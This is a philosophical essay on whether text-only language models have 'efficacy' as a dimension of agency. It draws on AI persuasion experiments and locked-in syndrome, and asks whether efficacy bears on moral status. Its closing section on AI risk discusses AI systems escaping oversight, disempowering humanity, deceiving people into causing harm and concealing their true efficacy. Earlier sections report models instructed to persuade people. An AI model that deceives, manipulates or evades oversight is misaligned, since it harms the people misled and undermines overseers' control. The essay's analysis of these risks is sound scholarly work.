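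*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public database of AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, draws this contrast in terms of harm. According to the index, chatbots often cause harm through users who act on the output, for example by running malicious code that a model wrote, while an agent can hack a website directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a medical example, in which one system suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to review and another administers the treatment through connected devices.

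Strictly speaking, a language model only calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A separate program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A text-only model outputs only text by definition, but this description already counts that program as part of the system. It isn't obvious why the system should include a program that picks the words but exclude one that executes them.

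One answer is that the agent includes the first program but not the second, because the model can't do anything recognisable without the first but can hold a conversation without the second. However, a woman can hold a conversation without using her hands, and they are still part of her, so this reason doesn't show that the second program is outside the agent.

Casper's team avoid the problem by listing whole systems rather than the language models inside them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when adding tools to an agent makes it a different agent. They leave the question open and suggest reassessing systems regularly during deployment. Dung could likewise say that his verdict applies only to the chatbot, and that adding tools creates a new system. The verdict would then be about one way of using a model, and the model might have the ability to do more but lack the opportunity.

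Some arrangements fall between advice and command. A user who pastes every line a chatbot writes into her computer without reading it is still a go-between, because she could stop, but she contributes almost nothing to the result. The chatbot's text may instead go to a second model that has tools. That model is also a go-between if it can refuse, but if it runs whatever it receives, it is more like the program that deleted the invoices.

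### What text does to a reader

A model whose output goes only to a person still changes something outside itself when she believes what she reads, even if she never acts on it. In the same way, a teacher who explains fractions to a child has changed the child before he does any sums.

There is now good evidence that language models change people's beliefs. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. It was more persuasive in both directions than human persuaders with a financial incentive, and this affected how much the quiz takers earned.

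*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger opponents. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human persuader or an AI model, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

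| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with the control group | How much larger the AI's effect was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models therefore moved opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

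The debaters had considerable advantages. They chose which positions to argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better than before, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

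The models normally wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied.

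The set-up matters more to Dung's argument than the lead does. Debaters and models could both influence participants only through typed messages, which participants were free to reject. If a debater who changes a stranger's mind this way has affected the world without a mediator, so has a model that does the same, as long as its behaviour is goal-directed.

Most of the change didn't last. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, between five and ten months after the conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But a temporary effect is still an effect on the world, just as a cat that pushes a door open affects the world even if the wind soon closes it. The change that remained also makes it less likely that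 participants were only telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

The participants had volunteered for online studies and were paid for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a stranger's political arguments that much attention unpaid. The experiments therefore can't show how much chatbots influence people in ordinary life, but minimal efficacy requires only that a model can have such effects.

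### Beliefs, donations and signatures

If the model aims to change a reader's belief, the reader is its target, and she doesn't become an intermediary just because she has to interpret and consider the text first. Similarly, a dentist can't pull a tooth unless the patient opens his mouth, but the patient's cooperation doesn't make him an intermediary between the dentist and the tooth.

A careful reader, however, compares the text with what she already knows and may accept only part of it, so the resulting belief is partly her own work. If efficacy reflects an agent's share of the control over an effect, a model should count as having less efficacy when it convinces her than when it convinces someone who believes whatever he reads.

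Participants in the persuasion experiments don't seem to have filtered the claims much. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes of opinion.

A text-only model's effect is mediated, however, when it depends on the reader doing something. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Those who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The model's effect was about three times as large as the canvassers', but the charity received the money only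 because participants decided to give it.

A second set of experiments suggests that a model's text can lead readers to act as well as change their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

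The researchers also compared versions with different models and instructions. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signatures.

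The researchers compared so few versions that they could have missed a moderate correlation. But they also found that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Getting someone to sign therefore seems to depend on more than changing her belief, as we should expect if the text can lead to a signature only through her decision.

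When a chatbot deceives someone, some effects that pass through that person may be as direct as effects that pass through a tool. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a woman that a link leads to her bank, and she types in her password. She decides to type it, but she doesn't understand what the chatbot is trying to do or decide to give her password to a thief. Criminal lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent. If a doctor gives an unsuspecting nurse a syringe of poison to inject, the law treats the doctor as the killer, much as if he had injected it himself.

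Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would reject the premise that efficacy requires unmediated effects, since ChatGPT-3.5 scores E.2 on their scale. Casper's team also relax the requirement a little by defining direct impact as impact with "little to no human mediation".

There are still good reasons to keep the premise. Without it, a king who can only speak would have more efficacy than his gardener, and we would need another word for what the gardener can do. The case for the chatbot also doesn't require dropping the premise, because a chatbot changes a reader's beliefs without mediation.

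### A goal that needs no help

Dung's own account also contains a tension. He grants that a language model has the goal of predicting text accurately. The model achieves that goal once it produces the right next word, and nobody else has to do anything. This sounds very much like efficacy.

Dung can reply that achieving a goal isn't the same as affecting the world. A correct prediction changes nothing outside the model's own output, just as a woman who multiplies 17 by 6 in her head doesn't change her surroundings. I think this is right about the prediction, but text on a screen is harder to dismiss. If a robot writes "102" on a wall, it changes the wall without human help, so Dung would presumably say it has some efficacy. A chatbot that puts the same digits on a screen seems to do something similar.

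He could treat the screen as part of the chatbot, but then he would need a reason to include the equipment that displays its output and exclude any equipment that executes it. It might be simpler to admit that the chatbot has a trivial effect on the screen, and that this effect hardly matters unless somebody reads the output.

Dung's definition is also too broad, because it requires only that goal-directed behaviour affect the world, even if the effect has nothing to do with the goal. A model that aims only to predict text would therefore count as efficacious if it happened to change a reader's mind. Likewise, the hair a cat leaves on the sofa while stalking a mouse shouldn't count towards its efficacy. Dung does mention acting on the world to achieve one's goals when he describes high efficacy, and it would make sense to require this at every level.

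Under that requirement, a pure text predictor has no efficacy over its readers' beliefs, because its prediction is equally accurate whether or not the reader is convinced.

Unlike models trained only to predict text, the chatbots in the persuasion experiments had further training in following instructions and giving answers people find useful. The researchers then instructed them to persuade. When a participant objected, the model could answer the objection and keep arguing for the same position. By Dung's test, such a model has the goal of changing the reader's mind, because ascribing that goal helps predict what it will write next. The goal came from the researchers, but his minimal standard doesn't require a goal to come from any particular source.

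A pocket calculator also gives reliable answers, yet Dung denies that it has goals. A model that completes a single sentence and stops is fairly similar. But a model persuading a participant over several exchanges adjusts its replies to what the participant writes and keeps working towards the same result, which no calculator does.

### Goals and speech acts of its own

A sceptic will say that none of this shows the goal is the model's own. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes people who think talk of AI doing things is only a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains. He separates the question of whether something is an agent from the question of whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action, which philosophers of action often treat as one. If a language model isn't an agent, none of its outputs are actions, and there is no point in asking whether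 anyone mediates their effects.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a standard that the language models of the time didn't meet. They hold that an agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on the ways in which it can act and on its surroundings. Its actions and goals must change these things in turn. A cat that has developed a taste for pushing objects off tables meets the standard, because its past has shaped what it now tries to do.

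A text-only model that starts every conversation from scratch would presumably still fail, since nothing it writes in one conversation affects its goals in the next. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that combining models with memory and specialised tools might eventually produce an agent. Both have since become much more common, so their argument is more persuasive for a chatbot without them than for newer systems.

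Another sceptical argument concerns meaning. When a person warns you about a bridge, she performs a speech act, which is something done by saying words. She also commits herself to the truth of what she says, and you can blame her if she made it up. A model's text may look like a warning without anyone having given one. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, uses speech acts as an example of external intentionality, in which a machine's symbols represent something only because human developers put the representations there.

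Longin wrote before ChatGPT, and his description best fits output that humans scripted. No human scripted a model's reply to a particular participant's objection about nuclear weapons, though a defender of Longin's view could answer that the model still gets the meanings of its words from the human writing in its training data. Wong mentions the argument that people who converse with chatbots presuppose that the chatbots are communicating, but people can presuppose something false, as readers of Rom Houben's messages did.

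The answer also depends heavily on how demanding the definition of agency is. Longin argues that no current AI system is an agent if agency requires intentions that arise within the system. But he thinks every AI system is an agent by the minimal criteria of Barandiaran's group, because something as simple as reducing errors would count as a goal. He rejects both extremes because neither can distinguish one AI system from another, and prefers a scale with several kinds of agency between the two extremes.

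Even if the sceptics are right, their view doesn't support Dung's argument. Efficacy doesn't require speech acts, since bacteria have efficacy without them. It does require goals, so a model without goals would have zero efficacy whether or not people stood between it and the world. Connecting the model to a booking program would let it book flights but wouldn't give it goals, so its efficacy would still be zero. Dung limits his verdict to models without augmentation, which makes sense only if those models have goals but lack the means to pursue them in the world.

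### The same sentence from a patient

Suppose a nurse reads on a screen, "There is smoke in the corridor." The sentence may come from a patient with locked-in syndrome, who selected the letters with her eyes, or from a language model that receives pictures from a camera, has instructions to warn the staff of danger and can only write to the screen. The nurse doesn't know which. In both cases, she comes to believe that there is smoke, and the ward empties only if she raises the alarm. Her belief is a direct effect of whoever or whatever produced the sentence, and the evacuation is a mediated effect.

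Dung denies efficacy to both the patient and the language model. But a patient who tells her nurse that she is in pain affects the nurse directly, so Dung is wrong about the patient. Consistency then requires crediting the model with the same kind of effect, provided that it is goal-directed.

This comparison between a person and a chatbot is only about efficacy. It may seem insulting because the patient has experiences and a life of her own, and she knows what smoke means for the people in the corridor, but these facts concern her awareness and her reasons. If we treat these as separate dimensions, we should be able to say that two beings are alike in one respect and profoundly different in others.

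The patient can also directly close her eyes or refuse an operation, whereas a chatbot that writes "I refuse" doesn't normally take away anyone's permission to do anything.

The model is much faster, however. In the persuasion experiments, a debater's average reply had 54 words, or roughly 320 characters with spaces. At 23 characters a minute, a patient using an eye tracker would need about 14 minutes to write it, which is as long as a typical conversation in the first experiment. A model writes five times as much almost instantly and can do so for many readers at once. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, a patient may influence far fewer beliefs than a model, even though both influence them directly.

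If we accept the comparison, we can't credit only the patient or only the model with changing a reader's belief just because of who wrote the sentence. The two may still differ in efficacy.

### Tools, closed chats and hired workers

Most leading models can now use tools, so whether a model is text-only increasingly depends on how people choose to run it. This change was under way by the end of 2024, when Casper and colleagues listed 67 agentic systems, about half of them released in the second half of that year. Fifty of the 67 specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer.

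Not all tools give a model efficacy. A search engine gives it new information but lets it change very little outside itself. Casper's team left out systems with no more agency than ChatGPT-4o, although ChatGPT-4o could already search the web. A tool that edits files, sends messages or places orders does give a model efficacy, because the file changes or the order goes through without another person's decision. If a user has to approve each step, she becomes a go-between again, at least if she could realistically refuse.

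A few models can also end a conversation. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its chat application, for rare cases of persistent abuse. Once the model ends a conversation, the user can't send further messages in it but can start a new one immediately. The effect is small but direct, because the chat closes whether or not the user agrees. If a model only writes that it would rather stop, the user can keep typing.

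A model that can close a chat isn't strictly text-only, since a program has to recognise its output as a command and carry it out. Dung could therefore treat this ability as a minor augmentation. But the example shows how little augmentation a model needs to directly affect something other than a belief.

Some agents hire people to do physical work. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model could directly change the prices customers paid, but it had to ask Andon Labs for human labour, offered at an hourly rate, to stock the shelves.

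| What the model can do | Direct effect | What still depends on someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a reader | The reader's belief may change | Anything the reader then does |
| Search the web | Almost none outside the model | Any use a person makes of the findings |
| Edit files or place orders | The file changes or the order goes through | Packing and delivering the goods |
| End a conversation | The chat closes | Nothing |
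| Hire a worker | The worker receives an offer or a payment | The physical task |

Hiring someone gives an agent very little efficacy beyond the ability to send the offer and the money, because the worker is a go-between, as a general's soldiers are. But hiring can greatly extend the agent's reach. An agent with enough money can make the offer to someone else if the first worker refuses, so it may need people for everything physical without depending on any one of them.

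## What efficacy matters for

If more efficacy gave a being greater moral status, it would matter a great deal whether a patient or a chatbot has efficacy. A being with moral status, such as a dog, matters for its own sake, unlike a window.

### Agency as a ground of moral status

The dominant view bases moral status on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think agency could be enough for moral status, even in a being that experiences nothing. Dung names Jonathan Birch, Nicolas Delon, Shelly Kagan, François Kammerer and Ali Ladak as sympathetic to this view, but doesn't commit himself to it.

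Delon argues in *Agential value* that a being has moral status if it has welfare, meaning that things can be good or bad for it, and that agency without sentience is enough for welfare. Some robots and AI systems could then have moral status even if they feel nothing.

Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, makes agency necessary as well as sufficient for moral status. But he also thinks that all agents are sentient and all sentient beings are agents, so his account gives moral status to the same animals as the sentience view. For example, a dog that enjoys the taste of meat must have some desire for it. If the dog also has a belief, or something like one, that there is meat in its bowl, it has a motivating reason to go there, which is enough for agency in Wilcox's sense.

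By contrast, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, hold that moral status requires consciousness. They think a future AI system without consciousness might be able to make ethical decisions in a limited way, but that no one could wrong it.

Dung considers three dimensions of agency as possible grounds for moral status, and efficacy isn't among them. He thinks a being needs goals to have any interests based on agency, but having goals isn't enough, because a bacterium's goals may not matter to it. Planning gives a being long-term interests, which may help explain why killing it would be bad, but an interest doesn't matter morally just because it concerns the distant future. Acting for reasons is the most promising of the three, because reflecting on its interests and endorsing them makes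 a being care about them.

Dung doesn't explain why he leaves efficacy out, but paralysis provides a good reason.

### The test from paralysis

If efficacy contributed to moral status, a being with less efficacy would matter less than an otherwise identical being with more. A woman who developed locked-in syndrome after a stroke but kept her goals, plans and reasons would therefore matter less than she did before. If she and another patient were in equal pain and a nurse had only one dose of painkiller, the nurse would have some reason to give it to the patient who could move, which almost nobody would accept.

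People who base moral status on agency can respond by saying that only some dimensions of agency ground moral status and that efficacy isn't one of them, or by denying that efficacy is a dimension of agency. If they reject both responses, they have to give up the idea that agency grounds moral status. The first response is the easiest for Dung, since he can keep his five dimensions and still say that locked-in syndrome diminishes a person's agency but not her moral status.

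A completely paralysed person can still have agency on Wilcox's account. He defines agency as the capacity for intentional action and derives it from desires and beliefs, which paralysis needn't remove. Someone who cannot move can still intentionally do a sum in her head. If only bodily movements counted as actions, his account would give her no moral status at all.

Strawson's weather watchers are harder for Wilcox to accommodate, since they have feelings about the weather but no dispositions to act. Wilcox grants in a footnote that desires like theirs couldn't provide motivating reasons. He replies that sentient beings always seem to have some desires that motivate them, such as for food and water. This may be true of every animal on Earth, but if weather watchers are possible, they are sentient without being agents. It would surely be wrong to make them miserable for fun, so agency doesn't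 seem necessary for moral status.

A defender of efficacy might reply that everyone above a certain threshold has the same full moral status. A locked-in woman is far above that threshold because of her awareness and her reasons, so losing efficacy doesn't affect her status. Efficacy could still affect the status of beings close to the threshold.

This reply is consistent, but it has strange results for those beings. A robot might have goals but no experiences, and reach the threshold only because it has a working arm. If its owner removed the arm, he could then scrap the robot without wronging it, so he could escape his obligations to it by disabling it. People who think the robot never had moral status won't mind this result, but they don't think efficacy contributes to moral status anyway.

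Efficacy can still affect what we owe to a being. According to Wilcox, Jeff Sebo argues that, given certain assumptions about interests and rights, many animals have rights to life, liberty and property because they are agents. But low efficacy can also increase what others owe someone. A woman who can't move gets little use from the freedom to go where she likes, but unlike a healthy person, she may have a claim to a wheelchair or an eye tracker.

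A being's power may also give us reasons to treat it well that have nothing to do with its moral status. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the moral patiency of non sentient beings part 1*, argues for including non-sentient intelligent agents partly because this would avoid conflict and make cooperation possible. These reasons are strongest for agents that can fight back or keep their side of a bargain. They would be weak for a patient who can do neither, so they can't explain why she matters for her own sake.

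### Tools and the moral status of AI systems

If efficacy doesn't contribute to moral status, giving a language model tools doesn't by itself raise its status, and a model without tools could still have moral status. On Formosa and colleagues' view, an unconscious model would have no moral status even if it controlled a robot body. If reflecting on one's interests and endorsing them is enough for moral status, a model that could really do this would have it even if it could only output text.

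Tools might still indirectly affect what we owe a model. A model that can keep files and manage accounts may start to pursue projects that last for months, and these could give it long-term interests if it has interests at all. Any change in what we owe it would then come from its planning, although the tools made the planning possible.

Access to a body may also change how people see a system. Dung cites research showing that superficial features, such as physical appearance, strongly influence whether people attribute mental states to AI systems. People may therefore sympathise more with a robot that waves its arm than with a chatbot that runs the same model, even if the two have the same moral status.

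### How locked-in people rate their lives

A being has moral status if its interests count, and its welfare is how well its life is going. Losing efficacy might make a person's life much worse without reducing her moral status.

Several surveys have asked locked-in people to rate their lives from −5, the worst period they remember, to +5, the best. In the largest survey, the best period had to be from before the paralysis. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) ran that survey, reported in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, through the French patient association that also helped Rousseau and colleagues with theirs. For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) visited Polish patients with ALS in their homes. The patients answered by blinking or with an eye tracker,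 except for one who could still speak a little.

| Survey | People invited | People who rated their lives | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues, 2008 | 168 | 65 (39%) | 72% at zero or above |
| Rousseau and colleagues, 2007 | 197 | 46 (23%) | Median 1.5 |
| Rousseau and colleagues, 2013 | The 67 who replied in 2007 | 39 (58%) | Median 3 |
| Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues, 2016–17 | 103 | 19 (18%) | Median 1, with 11 above zero and 8 below |

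In Bruno's survey, 91 people (54 per cent) returned the questionnaire, but 26 left out needed answers. The 47 people who rated their lives at zero or above had a median rating of +3, close to the best they had known. The other 18 had a median of −4. The two French surveys took place within about a year of each other and may include many of the same people, so they don't provide fully independent evidence.

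Thirty of Rousseau's patients rated their lives in both years, and 21 of them gave the same or a higher rating the second time. Bruno's team found that people who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner.

*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that patients' psychological well-being was generally reasonable or close to reference levels. Most of the studies that looked for a link between well-being and physical function didn't find one. In a Polish study, the five patients who scored zero on a scale of physical function all rated their lives positively, though they could still communicate with their eyes.

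### What the ratings say about efficacy

These results make it hard to argue that a life with very little efficacy must be a bad one, but they don't show that efficacy has no value for the people who lose it. About 70 per cent of the people in Bruno's sample had recovered some limb movement and 55 per cent some speech, so many could do more than blink. The unhappiest patients may also have been less likely to reply.

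The scale has a weakness too. The first weeks of paralysis may have been the worst of many patients' lives. If so, a rating above zero might partly mean that things had improved since then. Patients also rate their lives overall, and *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* distinguishes how people evaluate their lives from how they feel from moment to moment. Someone might enjoy most of her day and still judge that her life is going badly, or the reverse.

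Another kind of questionnaire, the EQ-5D, gives much bleaker results. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. According to Yoshiki and colleagues, three of the four patients who completed it in the Swedish study scored below zero, which is supposed to mean a condition worse than death. But three of the EQ-5D's five topics are largely about what a person can do. A low score therefore can't show that losing efficacy makes life worse, because the scoring already counts that loss as lower quality of life.

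A person can also be content without something and still have good reason to want it. Only 21 per cent of the people in Bruno and colleagues' survey spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Unhappy patients were more often dissatisfied with how well they could get around in the community. In interviews for *Quality of life after spinal cord injury*, people with less extensive paralysis said self-reliance and doing everyday tasks were key to their quality of life, though many also stressed making their own decisions.

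Some kinds of efficacy may matter much more than others. In Bruno's survey, people who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy, even after the researchers adjusted for anxiety and time since the stroke. Speech lets a person interrupt, object or call for help without waiting for someone to hold up a letter board. In Rousseau's survey, patients who could get around in an electric wheelchair in 2007 had a median rating of 3 in 2013, compared with −0.5 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, since only a few patients had no wheelchair.

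The surveys can't show what it is like to have no efficacy at all, because people who can't send a signal can't answer. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues had to leave out two people for this reason. The closest evidence comes from the completely locked-in man who learned to spell with tones. Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* (2022) describes an unpublished video in which he answers yes/no questions about his well-being, indicating that he appreciated his life and was rarely sad. Birbaumer, who shared the video, warned that too few such patients have had an interface for anyone to draw conclusions about the rest. The man also had some efficacy once he could answer.

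Other people's impressions are a poor substitute for patients' own answers. In the Polish study, caregivers, most of whom were partners or close relatives, rated the patients as significantly more depressed than the patients rated themselves. We therefore can't conclude that someone is miserable just because she has almost no efficacy.

### Efficacy and risk from AI

Efficacy matters differently when an AI system's goals conflict with people's interests. A system that relies on people to affect the world can't get far if they notice what it is doing and stop helping. Dung thinks low efficacy therefore appears to rule out scenarios in which a system escapes human oversight, accumulates resources and eventually disempowers humanity.

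But Dung doesn't think a system's dependence on people removes the danger. People can deliberately use a system to suppress or kill others, in which case the person between the system and its effects is part of the threat. The system might also deceive people into causing harm. He adds that deception can make a system's efficacy hard to judge from its behaviour, so the system might look more dependent on people than it is.

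The number of people a system reaches matters as well. Suppose one reader in a thousand would carry out a harmful suggestion, and 5,000 readers see it and decide independently. The chance that at least one carries it out is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99 per cent. If one person is enough to cause the harm, the others can't prevent it just by refusing.
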